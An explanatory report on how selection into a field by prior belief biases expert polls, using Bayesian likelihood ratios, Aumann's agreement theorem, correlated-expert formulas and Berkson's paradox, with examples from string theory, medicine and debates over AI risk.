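# Correcting Expert Opinion for Selection on Prior Belief

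## How prior belief decides who becomes an expert

Selection on prior belief occurs when a person's chance of joining a group, staying in it or speaking for it depends on what that person already believed about the question the group studies. This complicates the usual advice to ask the people who know most. String theorists know the most about string theory, but few of them would have made it their career if they had thought it unpromising. A poll of string theorists therefore reflects both how the evidence looks to people who know it well and which people chose to enter the field.

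*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, a short essay from an online forum, describes this as a general problem in which the best-informed opinions tend to be the most affected by selection. Its other examples are philosophers of religion, who believe in God far more often than philosophers at large, and the people who have thought longest about advanced AI, who are likely to take its risks seriously. Its author adds that supporters of a claim study it for longer than doubters do, so they usually sound better informed to anyone judging a dispute by listening to it. The author doesn't believe in homeopathy, for example, but expects to come across as less technically literate than a homeopath in a public debate.

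The relevant comparison is between specialists, who work on a question, and outsiders, who are informed about it but do not work on it. The target population is the people whose informed opinion a reader would want if nothing had sorted them by belief beforehand, and neither group quite matches it.

### Who enters, who stays, who speaks

A filter is any step that lets some beliefs through more often than others. Entry is the most familiar filter. *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2005) models entry into firms and shows that a manager with strong beliefs about the right course of action attracts employees with similar beliefs through people's choices in the labour market. A research field with opinionated founders should recruit similarly.

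Prior belief can also affect who stays in a field, and this can undo its effect on who enters. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI that April, said that only about 16 remained of the company's roughly 30 employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported his guess at the reason, which was that those who left, like him, thought the company was fairly close to AGI and unready for it. If he guessed right, the worry that drew people to the work also led some of them to leave, and a poll of OpenAI's staff would have shown less worry after the departures than before, even though nobody had changed their mind.

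Departures alone are limited evidence of how prior belief filters experts. Gizmodo lists exits and dissolved teams in OpenAI's safety leadership from May 2024 into 2026, but without the reasons for them, the list doesn't show which beliefs are filtered out or how strongly. Some worried employees also stay, as at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the race to superintelligence, two colleagues who stayed publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that concern increases with seniority.

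The same filter operates outside companies, though less visibly. A reader who finds the introductory case for a claim weak stops reading and never sees the advanced arguments. Suppose the case has four rounds of argument, each round convinces half the people who hear it whether or not the claim is true, and only those who are convinced continue. Of 1,000 beginners, 125 hear the last round and about 62 are convinced by it. Those 62 are half of the people who know the whole case, but only about 6% of those who started.

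Selection also affects whose opinions reach the public. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A colleague who thinks things are going tolerably well and returns to work gets no such audience, so publicity favours alarmed people who leave. Alarmed people who stay may be heard less if their employer controls what they publish. Kokotajlo described a chilling effect on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research on risk, and a growing say for the communications and lobbying staff. Questionnaires can also overrepresent people with strong views if those people respond more often.

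People who are already worried can enter a field, some of them can leave, and most of the opinions heard afterward can come from those who left. We therefore can't infer the overall direction of the selection bias from its direction at one of these stages.

### Odds, log-odds and likelihood ratios

To measure a filter, we express belief as odds and evidence as a likelihood ratio. Suppose a student gives a new theory a 20% chance of being true. The odds are the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false, p/(1−p), so the student's odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The student then runs a small pilot experiment that comes out positive 80% of the time if the theory is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the first probability divided by the second, 80/20, or 4.

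Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. A positive result raises the student's odds from 0.25 to 1, a probability of 50%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/80, or 0.25, and lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.0625, a probability of about 6%.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into addition. The student starts at −1.39, and each independent result adds 1.39 if positive or subtracts 1.39 if negative. Log-odds also make differences between small probabilities easier to see. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, mention two people who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten billion and one in a hundred. These probabilities differ by less than 0.01, which looks like agreement, but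 their log-odds differ by more than 18, the equivalent of 13 positive pilot experiments.

### Selection among perfectly rational people

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion* argues that the entry filter would exist even if all experts were perfectly rational and shared the same values and the same priors (the probabilities they start from, before any evidence). Three conditions are enough to produce it: people have met different pieces of evidence ("evidential luck"); they choose a field by something like the value of information, meaning how much they stand to gain by learning more about it; and a field looks more valuable in this sense the more they accept its premises.

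Suppose 1,000 students start with the same 20% prior as the student above, each runs one pilot experiment, and only those who then give the theory at least 30% consider it worth a career. If the theory is false, 200 students get a misleading positive result, move to 50% and enter the field, while the other 800 drop to 6% and stay out. If the theory is true, 800 enter at 50% and 200 stay out at 6%. Nobody has reasoned badly in either case, yet every new specialist polled would give the theory 50% whether it is true or false. The two cases differ in how many students become specialists, which a poll of opinions doesn't measure.

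The third condition matters most, and it can fail. Someone already certain of a theory has little to learn from studying it, and some people enter a field to refute it. High stakes also weaken selection on prior belief. If the subject matters so much that a 5% chance of the theory being true justifies a career, all 1,000 students enter and this selection doesn't bias the poll. That is a real possibility in research on catastrophes, which a person may join even if they think a catastrophe has only a modest probability.

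The bias in a poll of experts also depends on which belief the filter acts on. A commenter on the essay objected that string theorists need not believe the theory is true, because it is worthwhile mathematics whether or not it describes our world. The author replied that physicists who find the work either true or meaningful are still more likely to take it up. That is fair, but it concedes that the filter may not act on belief in the theory's truth. A filter on believing the work is fruitful directly biases a poll about fruitfulness, but it biases a poll about truth only to the extent that the two beliefs are correlated.

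Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. His agents are rational but begin with different priors. An agent who picks the action that seems most likely to succeed is more likely to have overestimated its chances than underestimated them. The essay's version is more surprising because it doesn't require different priors, and the main objection to it concerns this same point.

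### The objection from Aumann's theorem

Another commenter objects that rational people with shared priors would resolve the difference by talking. The objection rests on a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. Aumann's example is a coin of unknown bias. One person has seen it land heads once and gives a probability of 2/3 that the next toss will be heads, while the other has seen it land tails once and gives 1/3. When they exchange probabilities, each works out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

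In the student example, if all 1,000 announced their probabilities, each student could count how many were at 50% and how many at 6%. They would all become nearly certain of the right answer, so the entry filter would have no effect on their final beliefs.

The essay's author granted that shared priors were a prerequisite and replied that convergence would require researchers to tell everyone every belief faster than they formed new ones. This reply is too weak as it stands. Aaronson had expected something like it to be true, but proved otherwise in *The Complexity of Agreement*. Two people with a common prior can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1−δ, after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows. For agreement within ten percentage points nine times in ten, that is on the order of a thousand messages, and each can be as short as two bits. *Tractable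 Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends such results to procedures that make no assumption about how the data are distributed. The amount that specialists know therefore does not explain why they and outsiders still disagree.

A better reply is that an expert survey doesn't meet Aumann's conditions for agreement. He shows that two people can know each other's opinions and still differ. In his example, one holds 1/2 and the other 1/3, and each knows the other's figure, but the second cannot be sure that the first knows the 1/3. He also varies the coin story so that neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen. A figure of 2/3 may then come from one toss or from four, and the two need further rounds of exchange to reach agreement. The reader of an expert survey gets only the first message of such an exchange, sends nothing back, and isn't told how much evidence the experts have seen.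 The students also chose their careers before any exchange began.

If specialists and outsiders disagree publicly for years, then, at least one condition of Aumann's theorem has failed. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily, perhaps because they suspect each other of systematic error. Aaronson thought his own result pushed attention back to where differences in priors come from, and asked how far people should trust an opinion if they would hold the opposite one with different genes. In this report, "temperament" means any influence, such as genes, that moves a person towards a belief without bearing on whether it is true.

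Even full agreement does not guarantee that people have pooled what they know. Frongillo and colleagues imagine two people who each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and want to know whether the bits differ. Both say 50% from the outset, so they agree, but either would know the answer for certain after seeing the other's bit. They also prove that agreement does imply accuracy when each side's information is worth less to someone who already has the other's.

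### Other causes of the same gap

Specialists and outsiders can disagree for reasons other than selection. Specialists may have learned something, in which case outsiders ought to follow them. Colleagues may also have gradually weakened their doubts. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside an AI company depends on what the majority thinks and on the incentives people are under. Money and ambition can produce the same disagreement without any influence from colleagues. Guerrero uses the term "interested experts" for people who know a topic well and also have their own values and preferences about it.

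Specialists can also misread evidence after they enter a field. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, reviews the research on this bias, including a well-known experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. They showed people two invented studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and one finding that it does not. Supporters of the death penalty found the first study much more convincing, and opponents the second. According to the evidence Smith cites, intelligence does not protect people from this bias. Biased reading is distinct from selection, but it prolongs selection's effect by keeping later evidence from weakening the convictions that specialists had when they entered the field.

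These causes are hard to tell apart from observations at a single point in time. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, derives shared beliefs in a firm from a combination of screening, self-sorting and joint learning, and predicts that they are strongest among the more important employees. Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic are the most worried fits that pattern, but it fits equally well with senior people knowing more, or with the early recruits having been the most convinced. Financial interest seems to be the worst fit, because the company was preparing to sell shares.

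The timing of the gap between specialists and outsiders helps to show its cause. Selection produces a gap that exists by a recruit's first day, while learning, pressure from colleagues and pay produce one later. Showing outsiders the specialists' evidence helps to separate learning from pressure and pay. If learning explains the gap, outsiders should move toward the specialists' view even though they have neither the colleagues nor the salary. A gap on the first day does not prove the recruits wrong, however, because the students who entered the field had real evidence, which supported the theory when it was true.

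An outsider cannot use selection on prior belief to dismiss every expert consensus. In *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?*, Frances says that a dissenter might appeal to a selection effect, but holds that no realistic selection effect would explain why 99% of several thousand specialists are highly confident that the dissenter is wrong. That seems right for a field open to people on both sides of a question, such as the philosophy of free will, but it is much less convincing for homeopaths, whose occupation more or less presupposes that homeopathy works.

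Most fields lie somewhere between those two, and for them the student example leaves two questions open. The first is how much evidence a specialist's opinion provides after the filter. In the example it provides none, because a specialist says 50% whether the theory is true or false, a likelihood ratio of 1. But real filters are imperfect and real specialists keep learning, so their opinions may provide some. The second question is how to adjust a published number. The average across all 1,000 students is 15% if the theory is false and 41% if it is true, and someone who has only the specialists' 50% needs a way to estimate that average.

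## Bayesian models of testimony from a group that believers join

A poll of the student specialists has no value because their entry rule keeps every doubter out. Real fields let some doubters in, and Bayes' rule then gives the value of a member's opinion. Let H be the claim in dispute. A pollster picks a member of the field at random, and the member says "I believe H". The likelihood ratio of that statement is

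P(says H | H, in the field) / P(says H | not-H, in the field),

where the vertical bar means "given". The numerator is the share of members who would profess belief if H were true, and the denominator is the share who would profess it if H were false. Both are conditional on membership because the pollster was going to ask a member in any case. (The number of people who join can also be evidence, if more of them join when H is true.)

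Suppose 95% of members would profess belief if H were true and 90% would if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a reader who gives H a 50% chance moves to about 51% after hearing one member. The reader learns little from any one member, even if every member is competent and sincere, because nearly as many would say the same if H were false.

### Believers and doubters under the same filter

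We can derive figures like 95% and 90% as follows. Let k, the strength of the filter, be how many times as likely a believer in H is to join the field as a doubter. If a fraction a of the target population believes H, believers and doubters enter in the ratio k·a to (1−a). The odds that a member believes H are therefore k times the odds that someone in the target population does.

With k = 9, a field that is 95% believers when H is true and 90% when it is false comes from a population that is 68% believers when H is true and 50% when it is false. The same filter changes the value of a yes and of a no in opposite ways:

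| Who answers | Believe H if it is true | Believe H if it is false | Ratio for "I believe H" | Ratio for "I don't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 68% | 50% | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Members of the field | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.50 |

A yes from a member is much weaker evidence than a yes from the wider population, but a no is stronger. A member's no lowers a reader's probability for H from 50% to 33%, while a no from the wider population lowers it only to 39%. Dividing the yes ratio by the no ratio gives 2.11 in both rows, and would for any k, because k multiplies the odds of belief by the same factor whether H is true or false. Members' answers therefore remain informative unless, as with the students, the filter leaves no doubters to ask.

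This result requires that belief be the only reason people enter the field. If some doubters join to refute the field, or if newspapers seek out the one physicist who thinks string theory is a mistake, then doubters are also selected for their views, and a "no" loses some of its extra value as evidence.

### What a larger poll adds

The small gap between 95% and 90% becomes decisive in a large enough poll, provided that the members' answers are independent and the reader knows both percentages. Each yes multiplies the odds on H by about 1.06, and each no halves them. If 95 of 100 members say they believe H, the odds rise by a factor of about 5.3, which raises a reader's probability from 50% to 84%. If 950 of 1,000 say so, the factor is about 18 million.

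The same arithmetic can make a consensus count against the claim. If 92 of the 100 believe H, the product is 0.56, and the reader's probability for H should fall from 50% to 36%. This is because a 92% agreement rate is closer to what this field would show if H were false than if it were true.

Nobody knows the strength of a real filter that precisely, however. Suppose a reader is sure about the target population (68% believers if H is true, 50% if it is false) but unsure about k, and a poll of a million members finds exactly 95% believers. Either H is true and believers were 9 times likelier to join, or H is false and they were 19 times likelier. Both explanations fit this result equally well, and would still do so if the poll had covered ten million members. The reader can only ask which value of k was more plausible beforehand.

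Suppose the reader's best guess for k was 9, with a normal distribution for its logarithm and about a two-thirds chance that k lay between 3 and 27. A value of 9 is then only 1.26 times as plausible as 19, so a million answers move this reader only from 50% to 56%. The reader who knew the filter moved much further after a hundred answers.

Uncertainty about the filter therefore limits how much evidence a headcount can provide, however large the group. A reader can raise that limit by learning more about the filter, which is the aim of survey weighting, or by polling another group that formed through a different filter.

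Evidence from medicine suggests that strong filters are realistic, at least where money is involved. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. If the drugs were equally good, company sponsorship multiplied the odds of avoiding an unfavourable conclusion by about 12. But companies may also have backed the more promising drugs, so even with data on both groups, we can't tell how much of that difference is due to bias.

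### Agreement that adds nothing

The poll arithmetic multiplied one ratio per member, which is legitimate only if the members' opinions are independent once we fix whether H is true. Goldman works out what happens otherwise. Let X and Y be two apparent experts who both believe H. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is the ratio for X's belief alone, multiplied by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

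If X is a guru and Y a slavish follower, both probabilities are 1, so the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. That can happen if Y reached the belief separately, say by running another experiment, or if Y listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws that X had missed.

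The beginners heard four rounds of argument, each of which convinced half its audience whether or not the claim was true. They are therefore non-discriminating reflectors of whoever devised the arguments, and a reader who already has the deviser's opinion learns nothing from the 62 who came out convinced. Real audiences presumably find sound arguments somewhat more convincing than unsound ones, so real converts add some evidence, but a reader should not assume they add much without a reason to.

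The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should presume independence until we have evidence against it. Goldman did not accept this, because people who work in the same intellectual domain very often share influences, even if they have not influenced each other. He allows that near-unanimity among experts may justify siding with them, but he thinks a modest majority does not, because the minority may be more reliable or more independent. He would not think a novice should switch sides if creationist scientists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists.

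In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that the principle behind this argument is not true in general and that Goldman's formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is correct, but it shows only that Y adds nothing when the second factor is 1.

 

It is still unclear how many real followers meet that condition. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* takes up a similar challenge from Jennifer Lackey, who argues that followers do provide support if they think critically about their source. In Barnett's example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam, but only after satisfying himself that she is good at logic. An observer learns something from the matching answers unless the observer already knew that Chad's check had led him to trust Beth.

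Barnett concludes that an opinion counts to the extent that we could not have predicted it from the opinions we already had, and that opinions can be predictable for reasons other than copying. He imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person, Dawn, who judges by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If the millions say a chicken is male and Dawn says it is female, the two are equally likely, even if the millions have never met one another.

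Specialists who joined a field because of a shared belief are in a similar position. Barnett counts two opinions as completely independent only if, given whether H is true, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Opinions that have passed through a filter of unknown strength don't meet this condition. A yes from the first member polled gives the reader some reason to think the filter is strong, and so to expect a yes from the next member whether or not H is true.

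A field that believers join can be full of people who decide for themselves and still lack varied criticism. Wright (2024), in *Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes deciding for oneself from having a different perspective. Wright rejects Finnur Dellsén's purported proof that groups of more autonomous experts are more reliable, partly because it equates autonomy with probabilistic independence. Wright values both kinds of independence because they make criticism more varied and so make a mistaken consensus less likely.

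### The effective number of experts

When experts give numbers, such as a date or a probability, a simple formula measures how much their dependence costs. Suppose n experts make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then the variance of one expert's error, divided by n and multiplied by 1+(n−1)r. The average is as precise as that of a smaller number of fully independent experts, namely

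n / (1 + (n−1)r).

Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of experts is about 3.3. Recruiting more experts with the same correlation, r, barely raises it, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3 here.

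Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, who forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information, had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, they are equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters. This number may be too low, since the formula concerns correlated errors, and good forecasters' judgments also agree because they track the same truth.

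High correlation does not prove selection. In Broomell and Budescu's model, how far two judges agree depends mainly on how strongly the cues they rely on are correlated, so experts who read overlapping evidence will agree whatever drew them to the subject. Selection adds to this correlation. If each specialist's error is the sum of a shared part, caused by the filter, and an individual part, r is the shared part's fraction of the total variance. Averaging removes the individual parts and leaves the shared one, which is why a million answers helped so little when the reader didn't know k.

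The formula covers only shared error whose direction the reader doesn't know. If specialists are known to lean one way, the reader should first correct the average for that lean, because the average of 3.3 experts who all overestimate by ten years is also ten years too high.

A reader can also use the formula to decide whom to ask next. Broomell and Budescu report Hogarth's result that new experts add more value by lowering the group's average correlation than by being the most accurate individuals available. At a correlation of 0.3, going from 100 specialists to 200 raises the effective number of experts by 0.04. Adding one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it by 1, if the reader weights the two sources properly. Few outsiders are as accurate as specialists, but one with three times the error variance would still add a third of an expert, about nine times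 as much as the extra hundred specialists.

### Filtered arguments

The arguments that reach a reader have been filtered too, so a reader can't avoid selection effects by ignoring who holds an opinion and judging only the arguments. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, describes a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer says only true things, such as that the box has a blue stamp and that boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one, but leaves out anything that would discourage the buyer. If the buyer took each statement at face value, an arguer with enough pieces of evidence to choose from could make the buyer believe anything.

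Yudkowsky's solution is to condition on the fact that the arguer chose to make the statement, as well as on the statement. He supposes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads two to one or tails two to one. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. He says that the right conclusion could be almost anything, and a few cases bear him out:

- If the speaker had picked those three flips in advance, three heads have a likelihood ratio of 8, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 89%.
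- If the speaker always reports every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.
- If the speaker wanted to name three heads and would have done so whenever there were three to name, the probability is 59%.

The speaker says the same words each time, and only the rule for choosing them differs. Under the last rule, the clever arguer's, the words are still a little evidence, because a coin that favours tails would sometimes have landed heads fewer than three times.

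Having an advocate on each side helps. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when a question has only two sides, though many questions have more. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi 2018) surveys economists' models of this, in which experts choose their messages strategically. In a model by Krishna and Morgan, two fully informed experts speak in turn. The listener never learns everything, but always gains from hearing both if their biases are opposed. In a model by Austen-Smith, the experts have only noisy information, and it makes little difference whether their biases are opposed or alike.

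Those experts distort what they say to get the outcome they want. A specialist who joined a field out of conviction may report everything honestly, but the reader still gets one-sided arguments because the people who would have found the opposing ones didn't join the field.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument as filtered. Someone who knows a dispute well already has their own side's best points, so they should count a new argument from the other side as evidence and not assume that further unseen evidence favours their own. His advice to be suspicious is for people hearing about a subject for the first time, from one side only.

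### Sempere on arguments for AI risk

The forecaster Nuño Sempere applied this kind of reasoning to high estimates of existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In a forum post, he objected to figures such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 and gave his own estimate as around 10%. One of his reasons was that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, while no community had made a comparable effort to find arguments that it isn't.

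Sempere quotes colleagues from his forecasting group, Samotsvety, on how this happens. Someone whose first reaction is that the risk is below one in a million will not spend a career in the field arguing against its consensus. If asked for reasons on the spot, that person will probably give weak ones that specialists can answer well. Years of work might have produced a much stronger case, but nobody does that work. He adds that newcomers each tend to have their own objection, so a specialist can persuade them one at a time without facing all the objections together.

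This undermines a test that Goldman offers novices. Goldman thinks that if one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a rebuttal, a novice may reasonably take this as inconclusive evidence that the first expert knows more. One of the Samotsvety forecasters says that Christian apologists, libertarians and Marxists all sincerely feel that they win their arguments in this way. A side with far more full-time arguers will have more rebuttals ready whether or not it is right, so the likelihood ratio of winning the debate falls towards 1. The same forecaster points out that defenders of evolution, who were right, also built up a large stock of replies to creationists.

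The longest reply to Sempere came from an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI. The commenter thought people had probably spent more effort arguing against AI risk than for it, though most of that effort was shallow. He also argued that an imbalance of effort matters less as a debate ages. In his view, a tenfold difference is serious when people are looking for the tenth argument but minor by the thousandth, when a reader can examine the arguments directly instead of guessing what everyone has missed.

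That reply works if both sides have searched thoroughly for arguments. A thousandth argument for danger shows that one side has. But if the case for safety takes years of specialist work to find, as the Samotsvety forecasters suspect, a shallow search may have missed it. The reply becomes more convincing as more technically able people work full time on the case for safety.

The commenter's other, stronger point is that a large number of arguments for AI risk is not by itself evidence of a filter, because a true claim would also attract many arguments. To discount them, a reader needs some account of why the arguers would argue this way even if they were wrong. He thought that machine-learning researchers, a much larger group, had incentives to play down the danger. As before, the filter's strength is unknown, but here the two sides also disagree about its direction.

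Other readers disputed what Sempere's argument implies for moderate estimates. One, who works at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had found specialists' arguments fairly persuasive, then lowered their own estimate to near 5% because of worries like Sempere's. Applying his argument to that 5% would discount it twice for the same reason. This reader also noted that specialists have an incentive to exaggerate if outsiders routinely discount their estimates. Another reader suspected that people who say 5% often just mean "can't rule it out", and asked why so few say one in a thousand. If that is right, some moderate estimates are not discounted expert opinion.

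Sempere expected the imbalance he described to work against his own post. He had spent a few days on it, and a community could easily spend several weeks rebutting it.

### Comparing how probable the warnings are

A discussion on the forum LessWrong about estimates of global catastrophic risk began with the worry that the people who study a risk are those who already thought it was large, with Yudkowsky as the example. One participant advised readers to evaluate the arguments themselves if they can, and otherwise to estimate how probable the warnings they observe would be if AI risk were low and if it were high, then apply Bayes' rule.

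The participant then reasoned that even if the risk were low, somebody would probably make a living by warning about it, so one apparent expert's warning is weak evidence. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose 10,000 people could pass as experts, and temperament or honest error would turn one in a thousand of them into a full-time warner even if the risk were low. There would then be about ten warners in a low-risk world, and the chance of at least one would be over 99.99%, so the existence of a warner has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

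The number of warners is more informative. If a high risk would turn one in a hundred people into warners, we should expect about a hundred of them, and a reader who counts a hundred can rule out the safe world. But the reader has to know that only one in a thousand would become warners in the safe world. If that share could as easily be one in a hundred, the filter is again unknown, and the count no longer rules out the safe world.

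The participant also asked how likely it was that someone merely crying wolf would found a community devoted to better reasoning, as Yudkowsky did. Founding one is useful evidence that he is sincere, since a fraud would have little reason to do it. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, because someone who sincerely but wrongly believed in the danger, and couldn't get others to see it, would have the same motive to teach them to reason.

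The choice of likelihood ratio therefore largely determines the result. From a prior of 10%, a reader who gives the warnings a ratio of 1.1 ends at 11%, and one who gives them a ratio of 5 ends at 36%. The method doesn't settle which of them is right, but to use it both must say how many warnings they would expect in a safe world, which a reader who simply trusts or dismisses the experts never has to do.

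The participant also corrected the example, saying that Yudkowsky had entered the field to bring about superhuman AI sooner and only later decided that it was dangerous. If so, selection into the field favoured enthusiasm in his case, and his later alarm resembles the doubter's "no" in the table, which is stronger evidence than a believer's "yes". Its strength also depends on how the reader came to hear of it. Among thousands of enthusiasts, a few will change their minds for poor reasons, and those who become alarmed are more likely to be heard than those who quietly lose interest. His change of mind therefore carries its full likelihood ratio only for a reader who would have heard about him whatever he had concluded.

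## Statistical models of filtered opinion: Berkson's paradox, truncation and missing answers

The filter in the Bayesian models acted on belief alone. Most fields also admit people for ability, and when two traits both help a person get in, the filter can create a relationship between them that doesn't exist outside the field. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, described this problem in medicine. Some doctors removed gall bladders to treat diabetes because they thought gall-bladder disease and diabetes were related. Berkson warned that hospital records were a poor guide to whether they were.

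In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey works through a simplified version of the argument. In a population of a million, 1% have diabetes, 3% have gall-bladder disease, and having one doesn't change the chance of having the other. Each disease gives a person a 5% chance of being in hospital, and people with neither disease have a 1% chance. The hospital then holds about 514 diabetics, of whom 29 (5.7%) also have gall-bladder disease, compared with 1,485 (13.4%) of its 11,088 other patients. Diabetics seem to be protected from gall-bladder disease only because a patient without diabetes is more likely to be in hospital for some other disease.

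In Berkson's paradox, two traits that are unrelated in the population become negatively related among people admitted for having enough of either. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) uses university admission as an example. If ability and parental wealth both help applicants get in, the two will be correlated among students even if they are unrelated among applicants. For years the effect in hospitals was mostly a theoretical worry. Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues noted in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias* that nobody had supported it with data, and used household surveys of health care to do so.

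### Why the ablest insiders may be the least convinced

We can apply this to a research field by giving everyone in the target population one score for belief in the field's central claim and another for skill. The scores are independent and normally distributed, and we measure them in standard deviations from the population average. People enter the field if the sum of their two scores is in the top 10%, which means a total of at least 1.81.

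Among those who enter, the correlation between belief and skill is about −0.7. People of average skill need a belief score above 1.81 to enter, and the entrants among them have an average score of 2.2. People whose skill is two standard deviations above average can enter with a belief score slightly below average, and the entrants among them have an average score of only 0.7.

Skill has no effect on belief in this model, but the entry rule alone makes the field's ablest members the least convinced. An observer who polled the field might wrongly conclude that skill leads people to doubt the claim. In a real field it might also do so, but a comparison among insiders can't show whether it does. A better test would compare skill and belief in a group not selected for either, such as all the students on a compulsory course.

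The entry rule can even reverse a real relationship. Downey finds a correlation of +0.73 between the mathematical and verbal scores of about 1,400 young Americans on the SAT, a college admissions test. He then imagines a university that admits everyone with a total of 1320 or more. Among the 95 people who qualify, the correlation is −0.33. With a cutoff of 1200, the correlation is close to zero.

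The distortion is worse if a field also loses its strongest candidates to somewhere better. When Downey keeps only people with totals from 1200 to just under 1300, the correlation is −0.84. A forum post, *The Collider Bias Theory of (Not Quite) Everything*, explains why using the example of a school that groups pupils by their results. Pupils who are both clever and hard-working move to the top class, which leaves the middle classes with pupils who are clever but lazy, or hard-working but of ordinary ability. The top class has no upper limit, so some of its pupils can be both exceptionally clever and exceptionally hard-working. By this reasoning, the relationship between insiders' skill and belief should be most misleading in a middling institution whose most able and committed recruits move on.

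This happens only if both skill and belief affect entry. If people entered on belief alone, the two would remain unrelated among them. A recent dispute about elite performers depends on a similar condition. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people in science, music, sport and chess reach the top. According to Fortune (2026), the analysis covered 34,000 high achievers and found that among the very best adults, peak performance was negatively correlated with early performance. Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), replied that the two are positively related in the population and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* makes the same criticism of research on expertise in general.

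Nivard's explanation is plausible, but it works only if elite status depends on early performance as well as adult performance, perhaps because early success brings better coaching. If both kinds of performance follow normal distributions, a cutoff on adult performance alone would weaken a positive correlation without reversing it. Anyone who dismisses a pattern within a field as Berkson's paradox should likewise be able to name the two traits that helped people enter it.

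The paradox also makes some patterns more informative. If seniority at Anthropic reflects skill, selecting staff for both skill and concern about AI would make senior staff less worried than junior staff, so it can't explain why senior staff are more worried, as Marks says they are.

Choosing whom to quote can have the same effect. In the textbook chapter *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, McElreath considers the common impression that the most newsworthy scientific findings are the least trustworthy. Reviewers can produce this pattern just by selecting for both newsworthiness and trustworthiness, because a dull study then has to be more rigorous than a startling one to be accepted. If journalists choose experts in the same way, the most startling opinions in the press will come from less reliable experts on average, even if experts with startling opinions are no less reliable in the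 field as a whole.

### How far a filter moves the average

Berkson's paradox concerns comparisons among insiders. To correct a published average, a reader needs to know how far the filter has moved it. Suppose belief follows a normal distribution and only people above some cutoff enter. Their average belief, in standard deviations above the population's, is then

(height of the normal curve at the cutoff) / (share of people who enter).

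If the most convinced 10% enter, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the population mean, the height of the curve there is 0.175, and the average entrant is 1.75 standard deviations above the population mean. This average is the mean of a truncated normal distribution, one with part of its range cut off.

But few people choose a career on belief alone. Suppose entry depends on a score that combines belief with skill, money, friends and chance, and that belief correlates with this score at 0.3. The shift in belief is then 0.3 times as large, or about 0.5 standard deviations.

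| Share who enter | Shift if only belief matters | Shift if the correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.80 |
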